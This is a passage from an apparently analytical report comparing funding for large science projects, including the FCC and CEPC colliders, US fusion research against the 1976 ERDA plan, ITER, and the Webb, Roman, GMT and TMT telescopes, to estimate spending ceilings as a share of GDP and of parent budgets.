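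Under Shiltsev's cost model, the proton stage would cost about $28 billion in 2014 dollars, or $22 billion if the tunnel already exists. This assumes 91 km of tunnel, a collision energy of 85 TeV and 355 megawatts of power. The estimates follow US accounting and could be off by 30% or more.

### What the FCC would cost each year

*Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025) breaks down the cost of the first stage:

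| Item | Millions of francs, 2024 prices |
|---|---|
| Tunnels, caverns and buildings | 6,160 |
| Main ring and booster | 4,140 |
| Technical infrastructure | 2,840 |
| Detectors | 1,590 |
| Smaller accelerators that feed the ring | 590 |
| Total | 15,320 |

Civil engineering alone for the Future Circular Collider would cost more than the 4.6 billion francs that CERN counted for the whole LHC, which reused an existing tunnel. The new collider's estimated total excludes the cost of CERN's own staff and 1.26 billion francs of equipment for the highest energies. By Shiltsev's ratio, the project would cost 31 to 38 billion francs under US accounting.

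CERN plans to spread its investment in the FCC over about 12 years (CERN (2026)), an average of 1.28 billion francs a year. That is almost exactly the total that member and associate states are contributing to CERN in 2026.

The FCC would be a small expense relative to the economies of CERN's members. Their dues are about 0.006% of their GDP a year, and if they paid for the whole collider on top of those dues, the total would rise to about 0.012%. That is roughly a thirtieth of the share of US GDP spent on Apollo in its peak year.

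CERN intends to fund most of the FCC from its regular budget, and Physics World reports that member states would cover at least two-thirds of construction. Two-thirds is 10.2 billion Swiss francs, or 850 million a year for 12 years, which is 69% of the members' current annual dues. The LHC took about a third of dues, and at that rate CERN would need 25 years to raise the members' share of the FCC.

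CERN also plans to keep the LHC running until 2041, so it would have to pay to operate the LHC during much of the FCC's construction. CERN shed roughly 800 permanent staff to absorb the cost of the LHC, according to *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026). The FCC would require much deeper cuts, long-term loans or higher dues.

That still leaves about 5.1 billion francs to find outside the member states' share. CERN has four main prospects:

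- **Private donors** have pledged €860 million, or about 0.8 billion francs. They include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel. CERN (2025) described it as the first private support for one of its flagship projects.
- **The United States** has expressed interest. Its $530 million commitment to the LHC would be worth about $1 billion today, but the White House has since proposed cutting its support for CERN.
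- **The European Union** might contribute from its 2028–2034 budget. The European Commission's draft lists the FCC among 11 possible "moonshots." National leaders have not agreed on that budget, and their summit in late November 2026 collapsed, according to Euronews' *EU budget summit collapses as row over money exposes strategy clash* (2026).
- **France and Switzerland** would host the construction and receive much of the spending, so many other members expect them to pay extra.

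The donors' pledges and an American contribution about as large as the one to the LHC would together cover less than a third of the 5.1 billion francs.

### Support and doubts in Europe

CERN's management has backed the FCC for years, and European particle physicists endorsed it through a strategy review that drew more than 260 written submissions. On May 22, 2026, the CERN Council unanimously adopted the resulting strategy, which names the electron-positron FCC as the preferred next flagship. The Council asked management to negotiate a "financially feasible" funding plan so that the Council can decide on the project by 2028, after public consultations in France and Switzerland (CERN (2026)).

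The vote let governments support the strategy without promising any money. Benedikt, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), who edited the feasibility study, likewise noted that it did not commit any member state to building the collider. In October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN still faced difficult negotiations over the cost.

Germany has been the most important doubter. In 2024 its research ministry said it could not afford its expected contribution of €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. Three other CERN members said they were undecided. Germany pays 20.4% of CERN's dues, which would be about €3.3 billion of a €16 billion project, so its ministry apparently expected to pay more than its usual share. Even €5 billion spread over 12 years would be less than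 0.01% of German GDP a year, so Germany was objecting to the priority of the spending, as it did in 1996.

A commentary in the same outlet, *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* (2024), suggested that savings of 10% to 20% and general spending restraint could fit the FCC into CERN's existing budget. That looks optimistic, because even a 20% saving would leave a cost of about 1 billion francs a year, more than 80% of the members' dues.

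The main alternative to the FCC at CERN is the Compact Linear Collider (CLIC), which would fire electrons and positrons at each other along a straight tunnel. Its first stage would cost 7.2 billion francs, according to *The Compact Linear e+e- Collider (CLIC)* (2025), compared with 13.7 billion for the FCC's first stage without detectors. An upgrade to 1.5 TeV would cost about 6.5 billion more, so CERN could build both stages of CLIC for the price of the FCC's first. However, CLIC's straight tunnel could never hold a proton ring, so the choice depends partly on how much governments in the 2020s should pay to prepare for a proton collider that would start in the 2070s.

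Some critics doubt that any larger collider is worth the money. The theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that the LHC did not find the additional particles many theorists had predicted, and that there is little reason to expect a bigger machine to find them. This objection applies more strongly to the proton stage, which is meant to discover new particles. The first stage would mostly measure known particles, so it would almost certainly produce results, though governments may not consider more precise measurements worth $19 billion.

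### The dispute over China's collider

Chinese physicists proposed the CEPC in September 2012, two months after CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. The project became the subject of an unusually public argument in 2016, when Chen-Ning Yang, who won the 1957 Nobel Prize in Physics, wrote that China should not build it.

Xin (2016) reports in *Debate over Chinese Supercollider Goes Open* that Yang expected the collider to cost at least $20 billion and warned that it could become "a bottomless pit" like the SSC. He thought that China, as a developing country, had more urgent needs, and that the collider would take money from other sciences. He also considered the scientific case for it a guess. Sixth Tone adds that he expected foreigners to do most of the work, because Chinese scientists made up only 1% or 2% of the leading researchers in the field.

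Wang Yifang, who directed the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing and led the project, replied within a day. He put the cost at 40 billion yuan, then about $6 billion, and expected other countries to pay 30% of it. He blamed the SSC's failure on politics and bad management, and said his institute had shown with earlier projects that it could control costs. He also argued that experimenters did not need theorists' predictions to justify studying the Higgs boson.

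The two cost estimates are still hard to reconcile. Yang's is close to CERN's current price for a similar machine, while Wang's is close to the 36.4 billion yuan in the CEPC's 2023 technical design report. Lower Chinese construction and labor costs could explain much of the difference, but nobody has tested the lower estimate by building anything on this scale. Spread over ten years of construction, Wang's estimate comes to about 0.005% of China's 2016 GDP per year and Yang's to about 0.02%. Neither would have strained the economy, so Yang's stronger argument was that the money had better uses.

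China's planners have not yet approved the collider. In 2016 the National Development and Reform Commission rejected a proposal for preliminary research on it, though the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science ministry supported the work. The team completed its last technical design report, on the detector, in October 2025, but CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025) reported that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 would not include the project. China will instead consider other large science projects, including a smaller collider called the Super Tau-Charm Facility.

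Wang's team plans to apply again in 2030. If CERN's members approve the FCC before then, the team will give up the CEPC and seek to join the European project. This could bring CERN some of the outside money it needs. It also gives each side a reason to wait, because a government that lets the other build first may get access to a Higgs factory for a fraction of the price.

### How to use undecided cases in a forecast

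The FCC's 1.28 billion francs a year is planned spending, so it does not belong in a table of past spending. Most of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments has not been spent yet either, although a contract is firmer than a CERN Council resolution.

Undecided projects still provide evidence about how long approval takes. The LHC took ten years to go from its first workshop to approval. The CEPC has waited 14 years so far, so its total wait will be longer than that if it is ever approved. Statisticians call such an observation "censored" because the event of interest has not happened by the end of the study. A forecaster who used only approved projects would underestimate how long large colliders wait for money.

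Leaving out undecided cases can also make success look too likely. Of four large rings, CERN built the LHC, Congress canceled the SSC, and the FCC and CEPC are undecided. Counting only the first two gives a completion rate of one in two. The rate for all four will be one in four if neither undecided ring is built, and two in four if one is. It is unlikely that both will be built, given Wang's plan to abandon the CEPC if the FCC goes ahead, so leaving them out gives the highest rate in the likely range. Four cases are too few to estimate a real probability, but expensive projects generally take longer to approve, so a sample of finished projects will tend to contain too many cheap ones.

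A spending ceiling based only on completed machines will prove too low if CERN's members approve and finish the FCC. The LHC is the most expensive collider ever completed, and the FCC would cost about three times as much under similar accounting. A forecaster can account for this by calculating the ceiling with and without the FCC, then weighting the two results by the probability that CERN builds it.

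The reasons for the 2028 decision will matter as much as the outcome. If CERN pays for the FCC by closing other projects and spreading construction over more years, spending will have stayed at its plateau despite the record-breaking machine. If governments agree to pay higher dues, that would show they can be persuaded to spend above the plateau. A rejection over cost would be evidence that they were unwilling to pay about 0.012% of GDP for CERN at that time, but if the FCC is rejected because residents near Geneva opposed the tunnel, that would be little evidence of a spending limit.

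## Comparing plans with money received: fusion research

The goal of fusion research is to generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, which releases energy as it does in the Sun. A reactor would have to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms, at around 100 million degrees and produce far more energy than it takes to heat the plasma. Governments have paid for this work since the early 1950s, but have spent even less on it than on colliders. In 1976 the American program published the annual funding it would need to build a reactor by a given date, so its appropriations can be compared with a plan.

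### The 1976 plan

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a predecessor of the Department of Energy, wanted a demonstration reactor that would lead directly to commercial power plants. Magnetic fields would confine the plasma, most likely in a doughnut-shaped device called a tokamak. Because the White House and Congress would decide the budget, ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) laid out five funding paths, called Logics.

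| Path | Demonstration reactor | Total from fiscal 1978, 1978 dollars | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort | "Might never be built" | Not given | Not given |
| II. Moderately expanding | Early 21st century (budgeted to 2005) | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s (budgeted to 1993) | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
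| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

A 1978 dollar is worth roughly four to five of today's. From Logic II to Logic IV, faster programs cost less because, as with the SSC, running costs continue for more years in a slower program. Logic V costs more than Logic IV because it involves building many more machines in parallel, which raises construction costs from $5.7 billion to $10.8 billion.

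The plan is now best known through a chart that spread online after April 2012, when a group of MIT fusion researchers answered readers' questions on the technology site Slashdot. *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions* shows the five paths in 2012 dollars. The chart's main addition to the 1976 figures is a black line for what the United States actually spent, which runs far below the paths that lead to a reactor. The chart is usually credited to Geoff Olynyk, one of the researchers.

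The chart labels Logic I "fusion never", which is stronger than ERDA's wording. ERDA wrote only that a practical system "might never be built" at that pace. It described Logic I's budget as arbitrary and had not calculated a threshold below which fusion would fail. The researchers also had a stake in the argument, since the government was proposing to close their experiment and they were asking readers to write to Congress.

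### What Congress appropriated

Rowberg, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, compiled requests and appropriations for magnetic fusion up to 2000 in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000). The table uses those figures, along with Department of Energy figures for 2026.

| Fiscal year | Requested, $ millions | Appropriated, $ millions | Appropriated, millions of 2000 dollars |
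|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 32 | 33 | 126 |
| 1977 | 290 | 312 | 815 |
| 1980 | 364 | 355 | 724 |
| 1983 | 444 | 466 | 767 |
| 1987 | 333 | 346 | 495 |
| 1990 | 349 | 331 | 423 |
| 1995 | 373 | 373 | 411 |
| 1996 | 366 | 244 | 263 |
| 2000 | 223 | 250 | 250 |
| 2026 | 745 | 806 | About 430 |

US fusion funding, adjusted for inflation, rose more than sixfold in the five years to 1977. Tokamak results had improved, and the 1973 oil embargo had made Congress anxious about energy. In several of those years, Congress granted more than the White House had requested.

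Fusion funding peaked in constant dollars in fiscal 1977, when the appropriation was 0.015% of GDP. That is about a twenty-fifth of Apollo's share in its peak year, and a smaller share than particle physics received in 1970. Fusion's share stayed near that level for some years. *Data for Figures*, from Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, puts it at 0.0147% of gross national product in 1982. The 2026 appropriation is 0.0025% of GDP.

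The program was roughly on plan for a short time. In fiscal 1978 it received $332 million, more than Logic II required and less than Logic III. In 1978 dollars, converted using the price index in the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, the program's funding fell below Logic II, the slowest path with a reactor date, in fiscal 1980. By 1990 the program was receiving about $170 million a year, while Logic II called for $613 million. Through 1998, when Logic III would have produced a reactor, the program had received about $4.6 billion of the $15.5 billion that path called for.

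Congress tried to speed up the program just as it was falling behind. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1980) set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Congress found that this would require doubling the budget within seven years, not counting inflation, with 25% increases in both fiscal 1982 and 1983. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the 1976 planning committee, called it a "$20 billion, 20 year" effort in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*.

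The act authorized spending but did not provide money, which requires an appropriation. Congress raised the budget by 16% in fiscal 1982 and 2% in 1983. In 1987, seven years after the act, the appropriation was about a third of what doubling the 1980 budget in constant dollars would have required. The Department of Energy told GAO (1983) that funding constraints and uncertainties had kept it from submitting even the management plan that the act required.

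Congress reduced fusion's budget without rejecting the goal, and its committees kept praising the research. Rowberg found that support for fusion had risen and fallen with worries about energy supply since the 1950s, and those worries faded in the 1980s as oil became cheaper. The Reagan administration spared fusion in its first cuts to energy research but requested much less money for it from fiscal 1986 onward. The Department of Energy had also begun telling Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away, which made a large yearly budget harder to justify.

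The sharpest cut came in fiscal 1996, when Congress was trying to reduce federal spending. Rowberg describes it as a 40% cut, but the appropriations listed in the same report fell by 34%. Congress told the program to concentrate on science and to expect level budgets from then on.

Funding has since recovered to about half its 1977 peak, adjusted for inflation. That includes $171 million for ITER, an international reactor project in France, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative Funding by Congressional Control*. The department has requested $755 million in total for 2027.

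These figures leave out a second American fusion program. Weapons laboratories compress small fuel pellets with lasers, partly to study the physics of nuclear weapons without test explosions. According to PPPL's figures, the budget for this work rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999, while the budget for magnetic fusion fell from $350 million to $230 million. In those years, Congress was therefore willing to spend much more on fusion when the work served national defense.

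### Would the plan have worked?

The chart shows that funding fell far short of the plan. The plan's dates assumed technical success, so they cannot support the claim that full funding would have produced a reactor by the 1990s, though people often cite the chart for it.

ERDA's own dates depended heavily on results. On Logic III's budget, a tokamak reactor would start in 1998 in the reference case, 1995 if experiments went well and 2005 if they went badly. If a 1979 review found both the physics and the engineering poor, ERDA gave no date and called for a reassessment.

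Those results were hard to predict in 1976. Experiments were heating plasmas with beams of about 0.3 megawatts, and ERDA thought a reactor might need about 100 megawatts. Electron temperatures were a tenth to a fifth of what a reactor would require, and theory predicted that heat would escape differently as temperatures rose. GAO warned in 1979 that it was premature to assume researchers had identified all the problems.

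Congress did pay for the plan's first large machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, and expected it to demonstrate breakeven, where fusion power equals the power used to heat the plasma. Rowberg notes that researchers repeatedly postponed the decisive experiments. By 2000 the highest ratio of fusion power to heating power in any large tokamak was about 0.6, and a working reactor needs more than 10. One machine's record is not enough to determine whether the plan's dates were realistic, especially when the program was short of money, but it gives little reason to trust dates that depended on several larger machines working on schedule.

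Many fusion researchers still think money was the main obstacle. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* says the field was funded at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. Congress took the same position in 1980, finding that progress was limited "by the funds made available rather than technical barriers" (U.S. Code, 2010). Progress is slow when a program can afford only one large experiment at a time, and higher budgets would almost certainly have brought results sooner. However, those results might have shown that tokamaks worked but produced electricity too expensive to sell.

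Later cost estimates also suggest that the 1976 total was too low, because after decades of spending, the estimated remaining cost is at least as high as the original estimate for the whole program. Logic III's $15.5 billion is about $60 billion to $75 billion in today's money. In 2012, the MIT researchers thought fusion was still "about $80-billion away" in worldwide funding. The Kleinman Center's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid* reports that private companies now estimate they need more than $77 billion to reach commercialization, though that sum covers many competing designs.

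### ITER and the effects of sharing the cost

ITER is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes to heat its plasma, but it will not generate electricity. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began planning it in the 1980s because a machine of that size would cost more than any of them wanted to pay alone.

| When estimated | Cost | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Up to $10 billion | Not stated |
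| Original project budget | €5 billion | Full fusion in 2018 |
| Early 2010s | More than $10 billion | Operation by 2019, full power in 2028 or 2029 |
| 2024 baseline | About €5 billion more than the previous estimate | Full fusion in 2039 |

The 1995 estimate comes from a congressional study reported by AIP, and the early-2010s figures come from Physics Today's *How long is the fuse on fusion* and the MIT researchers. The other two rows rely on Fusion Energy Timeline (2026), a website that tracks the industry. Full-power experiments were expected to be 16 or 17 years away in 2012 and 15 years away in 2024.

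Shared funding slowed the project before construction began. In 1995 the American share was expected to be 25%, or up to $2.5 billion. Spread over ten years, that would have been $250 million a year, slightly more than Congress provided for the entire magnetic fusion program in fiscal 1996. The partners were due to decide in 1998 whether to build, but they postponed the decision by three years. Rowberg names this uncertainty as a leading reason Congress withdrew from the project in 1998.

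In 1993 a U.S. Senate committee worried that money spent on a new $700 million tokamak at Princeton would be wasted unless other countries committed to ITER. Budget cuts in 1995 ended the Princeton project. The remaining ITER partners finished the design without the United States, which later rejoined. Seven members are now building ITER: the European Union, Japan, Russia, the United States, South Korea, China and India.

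ITER members supply much of their share as components from their own industries. This makes the expense easier to defend at home, but a late or faulty part from one country can hold up all the others. A member can also cut its contribution without ending the project. ITER took about 30% of the American fusion budget from 2020 to 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. The Department of Energy has requested $77.5 million for it in 2027, down from $200 million in 2025. The department's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* had already tied lower ITER funding to a reassessment of the project's place in American strategy.

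### Private investment

Private investors put about $60 million into fusion between 2001 and 2005, according to the Kleinman Center. World Nuclear News (2026) reports in *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* that companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years the Fusion Industry Association has tracked funding. The six-year total is $14.24 billion. Marshall (2026) notes in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* that the technology remains unproven at commercial scale.

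Much of the money goes to a few firms. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak, raised $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

The $4.48 billion that private companies raised in the year is more than five times the Department of Energy's fusion science budget. It is about three times American public spending including laser fusion, which Fusion Energy Timeline puts at $1.4 billion in 2024. But the private total covers companies around the world. The same site reports that China committed $6.5 billion over 2023–2025, or about $2.2 billion a year. Adding Japan, South Korea and Europe, which pays for almost half of ITER, would probably bring public spending worldwide to at least the private level. Companies will also spread the money they raised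 over several years, so their annual spending is lower than the total.

Investors are betting on a quick result, and *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that about 70% of the companies expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. If the companies are as late as earlier programs were, private funding could shrink as public funding did. Even in this record year, worldwide private investment equaled only 0.014% of US GDP, slightly less than the share the federal government spent on fusion in 1977.

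### What a low plateau says about a ceiling

Fusion budgets stayed low because few people urgently wanted the result. Coal, gas and uranium could already generate electricity, and a reactor that might be ready in 2000 could not help with an oil shortage in 1979. The United States could have afforded much more. Logic V, the most expensive path, would have cost less than 0.1% of GDP even in its peak years. That is under a quarter of the share the government had spent on Apollo, which got the money it needed.

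OTA's figures show that Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, spent 0.029% of its national product on fusion in 1981, more than twice the American share. The American plateau was therefore not the most a country could spend on fusion as a share of its economy.

Fusion therefore does not belong in an estimate of the most that developers might spend on AI. It is more useful for estimating how far budgets could fall if demand is weaker than expected. Funding for American magnetic fusion fell 35% after inflation between 1983 and 1987, and by 2000 it had fallen by two-thirds, though Congress still officially supported the goal. AI developers have paying customers, which fusion has never had, but much of their planned spending depends on revenue they have not yet received.

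## Costs that outgrow their budget: space telescopes and large ground telescopes

Fusion researchers received far less money than their plan called for. Astronomers have had steadier funding, but the cost of their largest telescopes has grown faster than the budgets that pay for them. A government agency usually funds a new telescope from the same budget as its existing telescopes and research grants, so a project can become unaffordable for the agency while its cost is still tiny relative to the economy.

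### How cost grows with the mirror

A telescope's main mirror collects light, and a wider mirror can detect fainter objects. The light it collects grows with the square of the diameter, but the cost grows faster. Van Belle, Meinel and Meinel (2004), in *The Scaling Relationship Between Telescope Cost and Aperture Size*, compared about 30 ground-based telescopes. They counted construction costs in 2000 dollars, without instruments or operations, and fitted this relation:

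new cost = old cost × (new diameter ÷ old diameter)^k

The exponent k was 2.77 for telescopes built before 1980 and 2.46 for later ones with one-piece mirrors. Suppose a 4-meter telescope costs $40 million. An 8-meter telescope collects four times as much light, but costs $273 million with the older exponent and $220 million with the newer one.

Much of the extra cost comes from the dome and the steel structure that keeps the mirror aligned as it tilts. Both grow in three dimensions, which pushes the exponent toward 3.

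New technology has mainly lowered costs at every size, without much changing how fast they rise with diameter. After 1980, computer-controlled mounts and shorter telescopes allowed smaller domes. Segmented mirrors, which combine many small pieces into one large surface, then lowered costs further. The 10-meter Keck I telescope in Hawaii, which has a segmented mirror, cost $139 million. The nearby Subaru telescope, which has a one-piece 8.3-meter mirror, cost $170 million. Scaling Subaru's cost up to 10 meters gives $269 million, so by this comparison segments cut the cost roughly in half.

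Van Belle and colleagues had too few segmented telescopes to fit a separate exponent, so they assumed that 2.46 still applied. They predicted a cost of $1.4 billion for a 30-meter telescope, or about $2.6 billion in 2024 prices. *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy* (2026) notes that telescopes much wider than 10 meters would be unrealistic to fund if their costs followed the trend for one-piece mirrors.

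### Webb's rising estimate

The James Webb Space Telescope is a NASA infrared observatory with a segmented mirror 6.5 meters across. NASA launched it on December 25, 2021, after about 25 years of planning and construction. The cost estimates below are not adjusted for inflation, and those from 2005 onward include some years of operation.

| Date | Estimated cost | Planned launch | Reason for the estimate |
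|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $1 billion | About 2010 | Early proposal |
| 2005 | $4.5 billion | 2013 | New plan after design and testing costs rose |
| 2008 | $5.0 billion | 2014 | NASA's formal commitment to build |
| 2010 | $6.5 billion | 2015 | Independent review requested by the Senate |
| 2011 | $8.8 billion | 2018 | NASA's new plan, with larger reserves |
| 2018 | $9.7 billion | 2021 | Independent review after errors in assembly and testing |

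The first estimate, which Econlife (2021) gives along with the $4.5 billion and $6.5 billion figures, was never realistic. NASA had spent about $1.5 billion on the Hubble Space Telescope by its launch in 1990, and Hubble's mirror is only 2.4 meters across. *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025), an account by Webb's designers, describes the early hope that new technology would "break the cost curve." It uses a rough rule that cost rises with diameter to the power 1.6 and as the telescope gets colder, so a 6.5-meter telescope at about 40 degrees above absolute zero should cost around seven times as much as Hubble. Webb cost about three times as much as Hubble after inflation, so better technology probably saved a lot of money, but far less than NASA had hoped.

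Van Belle and colleagues put the cost of Hubble and Webb at $1 billion to $2 billion each and took this as a sign of rapid technical progress. But Webb's figure was a forecast, and the telescope actually cost at least five times as much.

A 2010 review led by John Casani, a veteran NASA project manager, found that the James Webb Space Telescope's engineering was sound and blamed its cost overruns on poor budgeting. NASA's 2008 commitment had left out known costs and provided too little reserve in the early years, so managers postponed work and paid more for it later. The panel's $6.5 billion estimate depended on NASA receiving about $250 million extra in each of the next two years. NASA received much less, which helped push the next estimate to $8.8 billion.

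In July 2011 a House appropriations subcommittee proposed canceling Webb, citing its cost and poor management. NASA had already spent about $3 billion. The Senate kept the project in its own bill, and in November Congress provided about $530 million for the year, more than NASA had originally requested. It also capped development costs at $8 billion.

By 2018 technicians had damaged valves with the wrong solvent, and fasteners had come loose from the sunshield during a vibration test. A second independent panel, led by the retired aerospace executive Tom Young, recommended continuing the project. The development estimate rose above the cap to $8.8 billion, and Congress raised the cap to match. The 2011 plan also totaled $8.8 billion, but that figure consisted of $8 billion for development and $0.8 billion for operations.

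### What Webb took from NASA's budget

Webb took one of every three dollars NASA spent on astrophysics from 2003 to 2022, according to The Planetary Society's *JWST and Astrophysics Cost Chart*. Aerospace America reports that NASA spent more on Webb in fiscal 2013 than on all its other astrophysics programs combined, and nearly as much in 2014.

Yet Webb took only a small part of NASA's budget. In fiscal 2014, Congress gave it $658 million of NASA's $17.6 billion, or 3.7%, slightly above the 3% annual maximum reported in The Planetary Society's *How much does the James Webb Space Telescope cost?* That $658 million was about 0.004% of US GDP, a hundredth of Apollo's share in its peak year.

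The overruns delayed other work. Astronomers had ranked the Roman telescope as their top priority for a large space mission in 2010, but NASA could not formally start it until spending on Webb fell. In 2011 NASA also withdrew as a full partner from two large missions it had planned with Europe, one to detect gravitational waves and one to observe X-rays. The 2011 plan took about half of the additional money for Webb from parts of NASA outside the science budget. InnovationNewsDaily's *New space telescope needs 'big science' support to succeed* describes complaints that Webb was cutting into robotic missions to the planets.

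### Hubble, Roman and the Habitable Worlds Observatory

In the 1970s, NASA reduced the planned mirror for Hubble from 3 meters to 2.4 and brought in Europe to share the cost, in order to win approval from Congress. The smaller mirror would have lowered the cost by about 30% under the rule that Webb's designers used, but Hubble still cost several times its first estimate.

Like Hubble, Roman has a 2.4-meter mirror, but it sees a much wider area of sky. NASA got the mirror from a US spy satellite agency. *NASA's New $4 Billion Space Telescope Just Saw Starlight* (Lee, 2026) puts Roman's cost at $4 billion. That is close to Hubble's $1.5 billion after adjusting for inflation, though the Hubble figure excludes the shuttle flights that launched and repaired it. NASA launched Roman on August 30, 2026, months before the May 2027 date it had committed to.

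NASA managed Roman more strictly than Webb. An outside review in 2017 found that the design had outgrown its budget, so NASA simplified it. *Webb Telescope Completes 30-Day Journey More Than 30 Years in the Making* (Thomas, 2022) reports that Webb's cost growth led to wider reforms in how NASA manages large science missions. Despite Roman's good cost control, President Trump repeatedly tried to cancel it (Rabie, 2026, *Trump Repeatedly Tried to Cancel the Roman Space Telescope*), but Congress kept funding it.

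The next large project is the Habitable Worlds Observatory, which would look for signs of life on planets around other stars. The 2020 decadal survey, in which US astronomers rank their priorities for the next ten years, estimated that such a telescope with a 6-meter mirror would cost $11 billion, or about $14 billion today. NASA is still developing the technology and has not committed to a cost.

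Congress provided $1.6 billion for NASA astrophysics in fiscal 2026, according to NASA Watch (2026). Four missions received 47% of it: Roman ($300 million), Webb ($208 million), the Habitable Worlds Observatory ($150 million) and Hubble ($98 million). If NASA spent a third of this budget on the Habitable Worlds Observatory every year, the share that Webb averaged, paying the $14 billion would take about 26 years. NASA will therefore need a larger astrophysics budget, substantial outside money or a cheaper design to launch the observatory in the early 2040s, as the survey proposed.

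### Three giant telescopes on the ground

Astronomers are also pursuing three ground-based telescopes much larger than any now operating. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), an organization of European governments, is building the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT) in Chile. Two groups of universities, research institutes and foreign partners each want to build one of the other two: the Giant Magellan Telescope (GMT) in Chile and the Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT), probably in Hawaii. Both groups want money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds most federal research in ground-based astronomy.

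| Telescope | Mirror | Estimated cost | Money from partners | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELT | 39 m | About $1.6 billion | Paid for by ESO and its members | Under construction, service expected in 2029 |
| GMT | 25.4 m | $2.6 billion | More than $1 billion | Final design, some parts in production |
| TMT | 30 m | $3.9 billion | $1.7 billion committed by 2024 | Final design, site unresolved |

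The American cost estimates come from NSF's *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024). TMT's mirror would be 18% wider than GMT's, and its estimated cost is 50% higher. If cost rose with mirror diameter to the power of 2.46, TMT would cost 51% more. The match is partly luck, since GMT would combine seven large mirrors while TMT would use hundreds of small segments.

The ELT is far below this trend. Scaling TMT's cost up to 39 meters gives about $7.4 billion, more than four times the ELT's estimate. This may be partly because ESO already had staff, suppliers and a large observatory nearby. The totals may also include different things, as they do for European and American accelerators.

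To make the telescope affordable, ESO reduced its planned mirror from 42 meters to about 39 in 2011, which by the power law would cut the cost by roughly 15%. ESO's members also agreed to raise their yearly contributions, and in 2014 ESO approved a first phase of construction that postponed some components until more money arrived. CERN's original two-stage plan for the LHC was similar.

### The National Science Board's limit

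The 2020 decadal survey recommended that NSF contribute $1.6 billion to a program involving both American telescopes. By February 2024, each telescope needed about that much from NSF, or twice that amount in total. That month the National Science Board (2024), which oversees NSF, recommended limiting the contribution to $1.6 billion and asked the agency for a plan to choose between the two telescopes. Even $1.6 billion would take about 80% of what NSF had historically received for building large facilities.

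NSF pays for large facilities from a separate construction account, which had averaged $187 million a year over the previous decade. At that rate, $1.6 billion would use the whole account for more than eight years. The NSF panel warned that funding either telescope without additional money from Congress would delay or exclude most other large projects. The projects it named included a radio telescope array, a gravitational wave detector, an expansion of the IceCube neutrino observatory and an Antarctic research ship.

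Finishing the design would also cost $103 million for GMT or $144 million for TMT, and NSF would have to take that from the same budget as astronomy research grants, which made up only $79 million of it in the 2025 request. Each telescope would then cost about $60 million a year to operate. Over the planned 50 years, that is $3 billion even if the annual cost never rose, more than the cost of building GMT.

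In 2025, NSF advanced GMT to final design and declined to commit more money to TMT, citing the "unaffordability" of funding two such telescopes, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025). Congress then directed NSF to advance both, but "at no cost to the Federal Government," according to the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*.

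Spain offered TMT €400 million and another €600 million in loans to bring the telescope to the Canary Islands, but the partners could not agree on how to finance it. *TMT Doubles Down On Mauna Kea, Declines Spain's $1B Proposal* (Dayton, 2026) reports that it was unclear where the rest of the money would come from. On December 2, 2026, NSF advanced TMT to final design after all, subject to quarterly milestones on its finances, site and management. TMT is not asking NSF for money at this stage.

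GMT's leaders hope to begin full construction in fiscal 2028, according to *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe*. They still need approval from NSF and Congress. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists Antarctic facilities and a computing center among its construction projects, but neither telescope.

### A limit set by the parent budget

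A project's parent budget, the one that funds it, can limit spending much more tightly than the economy does. The table compares what NSF would pay each year if it spread $1.6 billion evenly over the shortest construction periods that the two projects gave its panel with the $251 million that House appropriators proposed for the construction account in fiscal 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

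| Project | Yearly cost | Parent budget | Share of parent budget | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, fiscal 2014 | $658 million | NASA astrophysics, including Webb | About 49% | 0.004% |
| GMT, over five years | $320 million | NSF construction account | 127% | 0.001% |
| TMT, over seven years | $229 million | NSF construction account | 91% | 0.0007% |

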